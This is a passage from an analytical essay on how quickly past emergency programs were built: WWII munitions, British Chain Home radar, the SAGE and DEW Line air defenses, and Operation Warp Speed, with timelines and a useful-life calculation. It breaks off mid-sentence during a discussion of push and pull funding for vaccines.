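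The gold rush analogy helps explain why companies wanted to make weapons, but it is less useful for explaining how they got materials. In 1942, scrap metal brokers held out for even higher prices instead of selling to the mills, and Biddle and Biddle credit government allocation with easing the shortage. The government also had to stop companies from making civilian goods such as refrigerators, which was not necessary in the 1849 gold rush. Munitions output jumped in January 1942, when war orders surged and the WPB was created. Because these happened together, we can't tell from the timing how much of the increase came from money and how much from government control.

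The most plausible account is that funding began early and that controls were most useful where one shortage was holding up many factories. The factories financed in 1940 and 1941 mattered more than the celebrated plan of 1943 because they were ready when the orders came.

### A model for slower emergencies

People have proposed the war economy as a model for problems that will take decades. The Roosevelt Institute applied lessons from the mobilization to climate change as well as COVID-19. Rockoff suggests that the mobilization made Americans more confident that they could tackle big problems. Field replies that overconfidence may also have contributed to the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Vietnam War. He still hopes that the wartime example and the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines will encourage the country to lead on climate change.

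Mobilization is easier in some ways when the emergency is slower. A government with 20 years to replace power stations can train engineers first and spread out its orders so that builders don't all need the same steel at once. It can also keep using what it learns, because demand for solar panels will last longer than demand for B-24s did. Field's explanation of why the war brought little postwar benefit therefore applies less to equipment that stays in use.

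Persuading people to give things up is harder when the danger is distant. In late 1941, with much of Europe occupied, American officials were still arguing about how many cars to make. Defense spending later reached 43% of the economy, and voters would probably not accept that share for 20 years. Harrison adds that the large, underused industrial base and relatively protected supply chains of the 1940s would be difficult to reproduce now. A modern government could still copy the tax break of 1940 and pay for factories before it needs what they make.

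## Building before the attack: British radar

Britain started work on a chain of radar stations four and a half years before it declared war in September 1939, whereas American war production grew after fighting had begun in Europe. The stations, known as Chain Home, used radio to detect aircraft far out over the sea. They helped in the Battle of Britain, the German air offensive of summer 1940, because the Royal Air Force (RAF) had also worked out how to get the stations' reports to fighter pilots in minutes.

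### From death ray to radio echo

In the early 1930s Britain had no reliable way to stop bombers. In RAF exercises in 1934, 70% of the bombers reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew where and when to expect them. The main warning devices were large concrete mirrors that collected the sound of engines, usually from no more than five miles away, a distance that a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers in 90 seconds.

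The Air Ministry set up a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard in November 1934 to look for better air defenses. It also asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio "death ray" could disable an aircraft or its pilot. His colleague Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect. The committee heard this at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, according to Penley's *Early Radar History*.

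The effect was already known. Two researchers working for the British Army had built a prototype pulsed detector in 1931, but the War Office was not interested. In 1932 Post Office engineers reported that passing aircraft disturbed their radio reception. For about three years, nobody responsible for air defense used this knowledge.

In February Watson-Watt wrote a memo that combined two existing lines of research, as the data archive UKSSDC recounts in *1935*. One used radio to measure the distance to layers of the upper atmosphere, and the other found the direction of thunderstorms. Hugh Dowding, who ran research at the Air Ministry, wanted a practical demonstration before approving £10,000.

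The demonstration took place on 26 February in a field near Daventry, about two weeks after the memo. The team used a BBC transmitter that was already broadcasting and a receiver from Watson-Watt's laboratory. On its first pass, the bomber was too far east and the screen showed nothing, but on later passes the trace wavered out to about eight miles, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). The test showed that an aircraft returned a usable echo, but it could not measure how far away the bomber was.

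The government quickly released the £10,000, and four scientists had moved to Orford Ness, on the Suffolk coast, by 13 May, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*. They could detect aircraft 40 miles away by September and 80 miles away by the end of the year. The whole chain eventually cost about £10 million, according to *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* (Lynch, 2019). That is a thousand times the first grant, so Britain would have lost little if the idea had failed early.

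| Date | Event | Months from Daventry test |
|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | Air Ministry approves the Tizard committee | −3 |
| 26 February 1935 | Daventry test | 0 |
| December 1935 | Government approves £60,000 for five stations | 10 |
| August 1936 | Interception trials begin at Biggin Hill | 17 |
| August 1937 | Treasury approves the full chain | 30 |
| September 1938 | First five stations begin full-time watch | 43 |
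| September 1939 | Britain declares war with about 20 stations | 54 |

Lynch dates the start of continuous service earlier, to the spring of 1938. Based on the dates in the table, the deployment interval was 33 months, and covering most of the east coast took another 12 months.

The first five stations, ordered in December 1935 and due to be working by August 1936, were about two years late. When Britain nearly went to war over Czechoslovakia in September 1938, the only stations on full-time watch covered the approaches to London. Six days after the Munich agreement, officials decided to finish the chain by 1 April 1939, according to Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. Unlike the programmers who repaired computers for Y2K, they did not know their deadline, and war began a year later than it might have.

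### How Chain Home detected aircraft

A Chain Home transmitter sent short pulses of radio waves over a wide area, like a floodlight, whereas many later radars swept a narrow beam around the sky. Receiving aerials on separate towers picked up the echoes. Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system*, which reprints a 1985 paper by B. T. Neale, explains how operators located an aircraft from these echoes.

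The delay before an echo returned gave the distance. Radio waves travel about 186 miles in a millisecond, and they have to go out and back:

distance in miles = 186 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

An echo that arrived one millisecond after the pulse came from an aircraft 93 miles away. Operators found the aircraft's direction by comparing the strength of the echo in two aerials set at right angles. If it was equally strong in both, the aircraft lay midway between their two directions. Operators got a rough altitude by comparing the echo in aerials at different heights.

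A radar station could typically measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile, but its direction could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, which at 60 miles misplaces the aircraft by more than 12 miles. Two neighboring stations could locate an aircraft more accurately by combining their distances, because only one point out at sea is, for example, 50 miles from one station and 60 miles from the other. But somebody had to compare their reports while the aircraft was still moving.

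### Rehearsing without radar

Tizard wanted to know how to use radar warnings before the stations existed. He met a senior RAF officer on 13 July 1936 to get approval for trials, which began on 5 August at Biggin Hill, a fighter airfield in Kent. No radar was available, so the staff assumed they had about 15 minutes' warning of a bomber and practiced directing fighters to meet it.

When the bombers flew a straight course at an agreed height, the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Once the bombers could turn at will, the staff had to keep working out new courses for the fighters, which sometimes missed the bombers altogether. By April 1937, in 17 of 20 trials, the staff brought fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course.

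The trials exposed problems that better radar would not have solved. For instance, controllers often did not know where their own fighters were, so the RAF had to improve the radio equipment that located them. If the RAF had waited for the first five stations to go on full-time watch, it would have started finding these problems two years later.

Rehearsal could not replace tests with the real equipment. In a 1936 exercise at the Bawdsey research station, three operators watched blank screens, with the air minister behind them, until they could hear the approaching aircraft. One of the operators recalls in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* that the transmitter was too weak. It worked much better over the next few days, and Watson-Watt persuaded the head of the RAF to treat the system as proved.

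In the same exercise, an automatic device for showing aircraft as bright spots on a map at headquarters proved so unreliable that the staff abandoned it and used telephones instead. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group to find a better way of handling the reports.

### From radar station to pilot

The result was the Dowding system, named after the man who had become head of Fighter Command in July 1936. It built on methods from the First World War, when Major General E. B. Ashmore gave London's defenders maps with a common grid and a timed procedure for reporting aircraft. Ashmore later founded the Observer Corps, whose members tracked aircraft from the ground.

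In a 1990 talk published in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), the historian Derek Wood described how the system handled a typical raid. A coastal station detected German aircraft gathering over France and reported their range, position and height to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory. Staff there matched the reports from different stations, removed false tracks and gave each raid a number. They sent the cleaned-up track to the regional groups, which passed it to the sectors that controlled the airfields.

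The radar stations faced out to sea, so about 30,000 observers tracked raids once they crossed the coast. Group headquarters decided which sectors should send up squadrons, and a sector controller directed the pilots by radio until their leader saw the enemy.

Campbell puts the delay between a radar operator's sighting and the plot on a controller's table at 90 seconds. Filtering added to the delay, but in early exercises pilots had received so many contradictory reports that getting them sooner would not have helped. In autumn 1940 Sholto Douglas, a senior Air Ministry officer and Campbell's father, pressed for each group to filter its own reports to save time. Dowding refused. Douglas then took over Dowding's job, and by May 1941 he had decided that the central system worked quite well.

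### The third-best design

Watson-Watt's rule was to accept the third-best design if the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. Chain Home needed no new radio techniques, so companies could adapt equipment they already knew how to make. The engineers also acted on theories they had not fully tested. They first chose a wavelength of about 50 meters, partly because they expected a bomber's wings to reflect it especially well. Interference from commercial broadcasts then forced them to use shorter waves, and they dropped the theory when performance did not suffer.

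Germany's Freya radar was smaller than Britain's Chain Home, gave a sharper picture and was easier to move. Engineering News (2016) attributes this to the Germans aiming for "best" rather than "good enough". Major Gregory Clark of the US Air Force, in *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997), calls Chain Home a dead-end technology with serious shortcomings. He is right about the technology, since better radars had taken over many of its duties by 1942. But Radar Pages argues that if Britain had waited for better radars, it would have had neither the stations nor a practiced reporting system when war began.

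A small group could also make decisions quickly. Lynch credits Dowding with winning over the military, Watson-Watt with finding money and industrial partners, and Tizard with the technical judgment. Their main opponent on the committee was Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, who preferred infrared detection and mines hung in the air. The air minister dissolved the committee and re-formed it without him. Removing Lindemann saved time because he was wrong, but the same method would also have removed a critic with sound objections.

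Campbell argues that histories give Dowding too much credit and overlook officers such as her father, Douglas. She has an interest in the claim, but the day after Tizard's meeting Douglas did write to arrange the aircraft for Biggin Hill. Dowding complained that he had been told too little about the trials.

### Flaws in service

Chain Home could not detect aircraft flying below about 1,000 feet. The RAF added a second type of station, Chain Home Low, to cover the gap, but the first did not open until 1 November 1939, two months into the war. Operators also misjudged altitude and could not reliably count more than three aircraft. In March 1940 Dowding called radar "very capricious and unreliable", though better than nothing.

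Radar operators could not tell British aircraft from German ones at long range, as Dowding had reported in the summer before the war. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, RAF fighters shot down other RAF fighters in an incident later known as the Battle of Barking Creek. A court martial exonerated two pilots, according to the Battle of Britain Memorial's *The Role of Intelligence in the Battle of Britain*. The lack of reliable identification made such mistakes more likely, though the verdict does not establish what caused this one. The RAF did not expect to finish fitting its aircraft with identifying equipment until November 1940.

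### How much radar mattered in 1940

Historians disagree about how much Chain Home contributed. The Physics World book review *How Britain was saved by radar* concludes that the Battle of Britain would have been lost without it. Clark calls radar's pivotal role a myth. Lynch argues that the German air force might have failed anyway, but that without radar warning the RAF would probably have lost more fighters on the ground and more bombs would have fallen on cities.

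The events of 15 August 1940 support the higher rating. German planners thought northern Britain was lightly defended and sent bombers there from Norway and Denmark while others attacked the south. Radar detected the northern raids at long range, and fighters met them near the coast, according to Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*.

German mistakes helped too. Bombers badly damaged the station at Poling, but the RAF had a mobile replacement working nearby in about a day and a half. German listeners heard the new signals and thought the network was still intact. A longer campaign against the stations might have made radar look much less decisive.

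Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge the radar alone or the whole defense. According to Radar Pages, American radar operators plotted the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941, but no warning followed because there was no effective way to assess and report the plots. Germany had better radar than Britain in 1939. The combination of radar with a rehearsed reporting system therefore explains the British success much better than radar sets alone. Lynch's cautious view is the easiest to defend, because nobody can know how the Germans would have used an advantage they never had.

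### Raids at night

Watson-Watt had predicted in February 1936 that radar's success in good weather would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud. In September 1940 the Germans turned to heavy night bombing. Guiding a fighter to within three miles of the bombers was often enough in daylight, when the pilot could see them, but it was nearly useless in the dark. The RAF needed radar inside the fighters and more precise radar on the ground to guide them, and the combination was not effective until 1941.

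German aircraft flew an estimated 6,135 night sorties in September 1940, and British fighters destroyed four bombers. When bombers devastated Coventry on 14 November, killing an estimated 554 people, Fighter Command flew 125 sorties and shot down no bombers.

The RAF had rehearsed night interception far less than day interception. In April 1937 the organizers of the Biggin Hill trials were still reluctant to try night interception because it was harder. Tizard wrote in December 1940 that the disappointing results from radar in fighters were due to poor training, maintenance and engineering, "not to lack of science".

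## When the threat changes first: SAGE and the DEW Line

German bombers got around Chain Home by flying at night, and the RAF could respond by adding better radars to its existing system. In the 1950s the United States built a much larger defense against Soviet bombers while the Soviet Union was developing the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which this defense could not stop. An ICBM could reach the United States from Soviet territory in 33 to 46 minutes, and no fighter aircraft could catch it.

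The defense had two main parts. SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was a computer network that combined radar reports and directed fighters toward approaching bombers. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a chain of radar stations across the Arctic, meant to detect bombers hours before they reached American cities.

### A bomb three years early

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years earlier than American intelligence expected. Five days later an American aircraft brought radioactive dust back to Alaska. President Truman told the public about the test on 23 September, so the recognition interval was less than a month.

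George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited an Air Force radar station that autumn and found equipment left over from the Second World War. From January 1950 he led a committee that met weekly to study the problem. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the committee concluded that a bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude and fly low for only about the last tenth of its journey. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a low-flying bomber could pass between the widely spaced stations and reach almost any American city.

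Radar stations built closer together would close the gaps, but someone would have to combine their reports while the bombers were still moving. Valley telephoned computer manufacturers, who dismissed him as a crackpot because no computer on the market could process data as it arrived. MIT was already building one that could. Its engineers had started the Whirlwind computer for a flight simulator, and the sponsor was about to abandon it. In September 1950 they sent radar signals to Whirlwind over a telephone line, and an aircraft's position appeared on its screen. The following year MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to develop the idea for the armed forces.

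### How SAGE worked

Before SAGE, radar operators telephoned their sightings to one another, and staff marked aircraft on large plastic boards with grease pencils. SAGE automated much of this work:

1. Equipment at each radar station converted the echoes into digital signals and sent them by telephone line to a direction center.
2. The center's computer combined the signals from many radars into one picture.
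3. Operators pointed a light-sensing gun at aircraft on their screens to identify them, and decided which fighters or missiles to send.
4. The computer calculated a course to each target and kept sending corrections to the fighters.

Each center had two identical computers, so one could take over from the other. Both were down at the same time for less than four hours a year on average.

Schaffel's *The Emerging Shield* (1991), an official Air Force history, describes a simpler rival design from the University of Michigan that adapted a British naval system and relied on known techniques. The officers responsible for day-to-day air defense preferred it, and analysts at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, thought it more likely to meet short-term needs. But Lincoln Laboratory estimated that its own system could start operating in 1955, a year before Michigan's, and MIT's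 president made clear that MIT would withdraw if the Air Force preferred another contractor. The Air Force dropped the Michigan design in April 1953.

The first SAGE sector opened three years later than Lincoln had estimated. Michigan might have been late too, but the officers had good reason to distrust Lincoln's more ambitious schedule.

### Building across the Arctic

In the summer of 1952, scientists meeting at Lincoln Laboratory concluded that a line of radars from Alaska to Greenland could give three to six hours' warning of an attack. Air Force leaders resisted the idea. They suspected the scientists wanted an impenetrable defense, which would take money from the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force meant to retaliate after a Soviet attack. They also doubted anyone could build such a line on frozen tundra.

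A test line of 18 sites, begun in July 1953, had largely settled the second doubt by the following spring. Canada accepted the full line in principle in September 1954, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Line in the Ice* reports that the Pentagon gave the project to Western Electric that December. The United States and Canada signed a formal agreement in May 1955.

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Heritage* counts 57 DEW Line stations across 3,000 miles, built in two short polar summers. Crews moved 459,900 tons of material, according to company figures in DEWLine Adventures' *DEWLine Construction Statistics*. In 1956 alone, 25 people died in aircraft accidents while supplying the sites. The stations' long-range radars sounded an alarm when an aircraft appeared, so fewer than 20 technicians could run a typical site.

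The agreement with Canada came 33 months after the 1952 study, but finishing the line took only 26 more. Part of the 33 months was useful, because engineers were testing radars and learning how to deliver supplies.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Burglar Alarm*, written during construction, gave the DEW Line's expected cost as at least $400 million. The cost of SAGE is much less certain. According to Lincoln Laboratory's history, SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, gives an estimate of $10 billion. That would be a third of the $30 billion that a congressman said the country had spent on all air defense in the 1950s, so the estimate may include more than the computers and their buildings.

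### The missile's timetable

| Event | Date | Months from Soviet atomic test |
|---|---|---|
| Valley's committee begins weekly meetings | January 1950 | 5 |
| Air Force commits itself to Lincoln's design | April 1953 | 44 |
| Air Force takes over the finished DEW Line | July 1957 | 95 |
| First successful Soviet ICBM test | August 1957 | 96 |
| Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first satellite | October 1957 | 98 |
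| First SAGE sector opens | June 1958 | 106 |
| First American ICBM squadrons become operational | 1960 | about 130 |
| SAGE is fully operational | 1963 | about 165 |

Sputnik was harmless, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a weapon to another continent. When Sputnik launched, the Air Force had controlled the DEW Line for about two months, and SAGE was not yet operational.

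The Soviet Union was developing missiles before any SAGE center existed, so SAGE probably did not cause the shift to missiles. But the threat was still adaptive in the sense that it changed while the defense was being built. Bombers were changing too. In exercises in October 1956 and January 1957, American bombers playing the enemy used the latest jamming equipment and almost blinded the defenders' radars.

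### A defense's useful life

A planner can test whether a defense is worth starting with a subtraction:

useful life = time until the threat is replaced − time taken to build the defense

In 1953 SAGE looked likely to be ready well before the threat changed. That December, RAND guessed that Soviet missiles would be a real threat by 1960, about seven years after the Air Force chose Lincoln Laboratory's design. Lincoln expected the system to start operating in about two years, which would leave about five years of use before the missiles became a threat.

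SAGE took 5.2 years to reach its first sector and about 10.2 to reach full operation. The table below uses those times and three possible dates for the replacement of the bomber. It counts years from April 1953 and places events at midyear when only the year is known.

| Date when missiles replaced bombers | Years until replacement | Useful life of first sector | Useful life of full system |
|---|---|---|---|
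| October 1957, Sputnik | 4.5 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| 1960, RAND's forecast | 7.2 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| October 1962, Cuban missile crisis | 9.5 | 4.3 | −0.7 |

The first date is too early, because one satellite launch did not give the Soviet Union a force of missiles. The last date, the Cuban missile crisis, is the most generous, but the full system was late even by that date. During the crisis, about 200 bombers were still the largest part of the Soviet force that could reach North America.

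The calculation treats SAGE as opening all at once, but each sector gave some protection from the day it began operating. It also treats the shift from bombers to missiles as a single event, although the two threats existed side by side for decades. These simplifications make SAGE look somewhat worse than it was.

More money or better management might have saved a year or two of construction, and each year saved would have added a year of use. But no realistic saving would have made the full system ready before Sputnik. Builders can control how long construction takes but not when the threat changes, which is a serious problem when the threat develops as quickly as AI capabilities have.

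### What the builders knew

The people in charge expected the change. While the Air Force was still choosing between Lincoln and Michigan, General Benjamin Chidlaw, who commanded American air defenses, proposed that Lincoln work on missiles instead of bombers. General Nathan Twining replied for the Air Staff that the shift from bombers to missiles would be gradual and not complete by 1960.

In a December 1953 report, RAND predicted that Soviet missiles would eventually "make obsolete nearly the entire air defense system". It advised against starting any major new weapon for use solely against bombers. It did not oppose building SAGE, but wrongly assumed SAGE could also help against missiles. *Burglar Alarm* predicted that by the time the DEW Line opened, the military would be looking for ways to deal with supersonic bombers and then with missiles.

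The work continued partly because Americans overestimated the Soviet bomber force. At air shows in 1954 and 1955, the Soviet Union displayed a new jet bomber, probably flying the same aircraft past more than once. The CIA then warned in 1955 that Soviet long-range air power could exceed America's by 1959. U-2 spy flights later showed that the feared "bomber gap" did not exist.

Money already spent also kept SAGE going. In 1956 Congress was shocked to learn that its communications would cost about $200 million a year, but by then, Schaffel writes, the government had invested too much to withdraw. Past spending is a poor reason to continue, but finishing a half-built system costs less than starting over, and Soviet bombers still existed.

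Air Force planners also expected the Soviet Union to strike first with missiles and then with bombers. General Laurence Kuter, who took over North American air defense in 1959, believed the Soviet Union could send about 200 bombers until at least 1970.

### Cuts and a new warning system

In June 1959 the Defense Department's Master Air Defense Plan cut back SAGE, planned fewer long-range antiaircraft missile squadrons and canceled an improved interceptor. It also cut funding for radars that would have covered gaps at low altitude or resisted jamming. The Air Force had planned 32 SAGE direction centers. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 that opened, and Schaffel counts 21 in the continental United States.

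The cuts saved money but weakened the remaining system. Its designers had rejected underground centers as too expensive and relied on neighboring centers to take over if one was destroyed. The cuts left fewer centers to do this. The buildings could withstand a blast of only 5 pounds per square inch, and eight direction centers were on or near American bomber bases or missile sites, which Soviet missiles would probably hit first. SAGE might therefore have been destroyed before any bombers arrived.

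The Air Force proposed moving the main control centers 300 to 500 feet underground. A presidential committee found in February 1960 that their communications would still be vulnerable, so the Air Force chose cheaper backup centers at radar stations.

The DEW Line could not detect missiles in time to help, so the United States needed another warning system. The Air Force had asked for one in June 1955, but the Defense Department showed little interest. After Sputnik, the Department and Congress quickly approved three large radar stations, in Greenland, Alaska and England. The first opened on 31 December 1960, 38 months after Sputnik. These stations could give at least 15 minutes' warning, whereas the DEW Line's planners had hoped for at least three hours.

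### Was it wasted?

The best argument for finishing SAGE is that bombers remained dangerous for years after Sputnik. *Searching the Skies* (Winkler 1997), a history of American Cold War radar, counts the ability to defend against bombers among President Kennedy's military advantages in the Cuban missile crisis. Most of the Soviet long-range force was bombers, which would have had to fly through that defense.

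The argument for air defense weakened as Soviet missiles multiplied. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, reasoned that the missiles could destroy the air defenses before the bombers came. In 1974 one of his successors, James Schlesinger, told the Senate that bomber defense had little practical value without a defense against missiles. This reasoning was sound for an all-out attack, but some air defense was still useful against smaller threats. In October 1969 a defecting Cuban pilot landed an armed jet undetected at an Air Force base in Florida.

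The DEW Line's second purpose was to give American bombers an hour of warning, so that they could take off before an attack destroyed them. A Soviet leader then had to expect retaliation even if air defenses failed to shoot down the attacking bombers. General Earle Partridge, who succeeded Chidlaw, said that his command's main mission was to defend the bases of the Strategic Air Command. No one can know how much the warning deterred an attack, since the Soviet Union may never have intended one. Warning outlasted interception as a goal, and by 1974 the Air Force's chief of staff was describing its air defenses as a means of surveillance and warning, no longer of stopping a bomber attack.

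SAGE's computer technology also had lasting uses. To make the Whirlwind computer reliable, Jay Forrester's team at MIT invented magnetic-core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetic rings. After they installed it in August 1953, the average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks. IBM sold a commercial computer with core memory in 1955, and the technology remained standard until the 1970s. At the project's peak, 7,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE, according to the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*. RAND's programming division for SAGE grew to 1,000 people and became a separate organization.

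The computing benefits do not show that the country needed all of SAGE. Core memory was in commercial use three years before the first sector opened, so the research alone would have produced it. Engineers could learn to write and run very large programs only by building something very large, so that benefit is harder to separate from the construction. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, SAGE operated until 1983, long after missiles had become the main threat.

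## Developing in parallel: Operation Warp Speed

SAGE needed years of engineering before its first center could direct a fighter, whereas scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days and testing it took most of a year. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 13 January, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the sequence of their vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

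Operation Warp Speed was the American government's attempt to shorten the remaining work on a COVID-19 vaccine. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense launched it on 15 May 2020 with a goal of 300 million doses, the first of them by January 2021. Officials paid companies to take steps in parallel that they would normally take one after another. On 11 December, 210 days after the launch, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine, developed by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, for emergency use.

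### Where to start the count

| Event | Date in 2020 | Days from published sequence | Days from program launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities share the sequence | 11 January | 0 | −125 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March | 65 | −60 |
| Operation Warp Speed begins | 15 May | 125 | 0 |
| Pfizer and Moderna start their final trials | 27 July | 198 | 73 |
| Pfizer applies for authorization | 20 November | 314 | 189 |
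| FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 11 December | 335 | 210 |
| FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 18 December | 342 | 217 |

The 326-day record mentioned earlier ends with Britain's authorization of the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December. Other counts are shorter because they start later. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues) says the program cut a typical ten-year timeline to ten months, while Bonvillian (2024) gives eight months. An eight-month count has to start around April, when volunteers had already received Moderna's vaccine.

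Developing a Covid-19 vaccine took ten months. The usual time from conception to license is 10 to 20 years, according to *Disease X ver1.0*. In February 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease research, predicted a vaccine in 12 to 18 months, and many people doubted him, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*.

Robert Kadlec, a senior health official, and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, wrote the proposal for Operation Warp Speed in April, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*, and the program launched within weeks. The launch came 106 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Scientists and companies had already started work by then, so the late start did less harm than it would have in an effort that needed a government order to begin.

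### The ordinary sequence and the 2020 one

A company normally starts with laboratory and animal studies. In phase 1 it tests the vaccine's safety on fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. In phase 2 it gives the vaccine to up to several hundred people and looks for common side effects and signs that the vaccine works. In phase 3 it measures how well the vaccine prevents disease, usually in hundreds to thousands of people. The FDA then reviews the results, and the company starts manufacturing on a large scale.

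Companies work in this order largely to save money. Reaching the middle of phase 2 costs an estimated $31 million to $68 million, according to *The early landscape of coronavirus disease 2019 vaccine development in the UK*, and the later stages cost much more. Since most candidates fail, a company that waits for each result before paying for the next step avoids most of the expense of a failure, but development takes longer.

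GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit based partly on questionnaires to all six companies in the program, shows what they did differently.

| Step | Ordinary practice | Practice in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal safety studies | Before the first human trial | During human trials, or data from similar vaccines | Overlapped or replaced |
| Choice of dose | Search for the smallest effective dose | One company took a dose likely to work, perhaps higher than necessary | Shortened |
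| Phases 1 and 3 | Phase 1 ends long before phase 3 begins | Every phase 3 trial began before phase 1 had ended | Overlapped |
| Review of phase 2 data | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Shortened |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After approval | During trials | Overlapped |
| Waiting for infections | As long as it takes | As long as it takes, in very large trials | Shortened only by size |
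| Safety follow-up | At least six months for a full license | About two months for emergency use | Shortened, with a minimum |

Every company still collected early safety and antibody results from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands. The trial phases could overlap because a company needs the first few weeks of phase 1 data to judge whether a vaccine is too dangerous to continue, and it can make that judgment without waiting for the last volunteer's final check-up.

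The FDA also saved time by reviewing trial data as they arrived. It once turned a letter into formal guidance for companies in two weeks, a process that typically takes a year.

### Waiting for people to fall ill

In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci reports that Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientific adviser and a former drug company executive, said his team had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't". Most of the parts they could not accelerate were in Phase 3.

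In a phase 3 trial, half the volunteers receive the vaccine and half receive a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Researchers then wait for some of them to catch the disease in ordinary life. In Pfizer's trial, 170 people fell ill, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly:

1 − 8 ÷ 162 = 95%

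No one can order infections to happen sooner, but a larger trial collects them faster. Ignoring the few cases among vaccinated people, the wait is roughly:

months = cases needed ÷ (people in the placebo group × share who fall ill each month)

If researchers need 150 cases and 0.5% of the placebo group falls ill each month, they wait two months with a placebo group of 15,000 and six months with one of 5,000. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who supported the program from the beginning, argues in the Marginal Revolution blog post *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* that trials are the most expensive part of development, and that generous government funding made them large and therefore quick.

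The wait also depends on how quickly people are falling ill. If only 0.1% of the 15,000 fell ill each month, researchers would need ten months. In the spring of 2020, some experts worried that the virus might be too well controlled for trials to work. Instead, infections surged in the second half of the year, which was terrible for the public but shortened the trials.

In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed replacing phase 3 trials with challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. They expected this to save months and thousands of lives. Neither Pfizer nor Moderna relied on a challenge trial for authorization, and the safety follow-up limited how much time one could have saved. Someone who joined Pfizer's trial on its first day received a second dose three weeks later and completed two months of follow-up around day 82. Pfizer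 applied for authorization on day 116 of the trial. Under the same safety rule, a challenge trial that started on the same day as Pfizer's trial could have saved five weeks at most. Starting one in the spring would have helped more, but researchers would still have had to vaccinate thousands of people to look for side effects.

The FDA's minimum of about two months of follow-up was a reasonable compromise, because most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. Detecting very rare ones requires vaccinating more people, and extra months of follow-up do little to help. By January 2021, monitors had found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, the trial's roughly 43,000 doses would have produced half a case on average, and the trial had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

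### Paying for factories early

If a factory costs $500 million and its vaccine has a 30% chance of working, a company that builds the factory before the trial results are in has a 70% chance of losing the money, an expected loss of $350 million. The company will probably sell its doses at a similar price whether they arrive in December or the following June, so it gains little from hurrying, even though earlier doses would greatly benefit the public.

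The government therefore took on most of the risk. It offered Moderna up to $483 million for early trials, another $472 million for later ones and up to $1.5 billion to make and deliver 100 million doses, according to *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023). Army engineers oversaw factory expansion. By January 2021, five of the six companies had begun commercial-scale manufacturing, although the FDA had authorized only two of their vaccines. Americans received the first doses on 14 December 2020, three days after the first authorization.

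In early March 2020, before Operation Warp Speed began, an Australian team planned to run full-scale vaccine manufacturing alongside its trials. It won support from the Queensland and Australian governments and from foundations. The United States later provided enough money for six companies to do the same at once.

How much time the early factories saved is uncertain. D'Souza and colleagues cite a model in which having the program's manufacturing capacity three months sooner reduced pandemic harm in the United States by $390 billion. The three months are an assumption, so the figure estimates what that saving would have been worth and does not establish that the factories achieved it.

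Building manufacturing capacity early did not produce enough doses, either. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million by the end of 2020, about ten times too many, according to BioCentury. Companies had released only 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. Manufacturing became the bottleneck once the trials had succeeded.

### Paying for attempts and paying for success

Economists call money that covers a company's costs in advance "push" funding, and money that depends on a result "pull" funding. The program used both. Its main form of pull funding was the advance purchase, a contract to buy doses that was signed before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* explains that Pfizer would receive about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or $20 each, but only if it made a working vaccine. Companies had reason to want such a guarantee.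 Tabarrok notes that in earlier pandemics the disease had disappeared while vaccines were still in development, leaving their makers with little return on their investment.

Pull funding becomes expensive when it has to attract unlikely candidates. D’Souza and colleagues imagine two companies that must each spend $1 billion. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%. The weaker company will take part only if success pays $10 billion, since 10% of $10 billion just covers its costs. If the government has to offer both companies the same prize, it should expect to pay:

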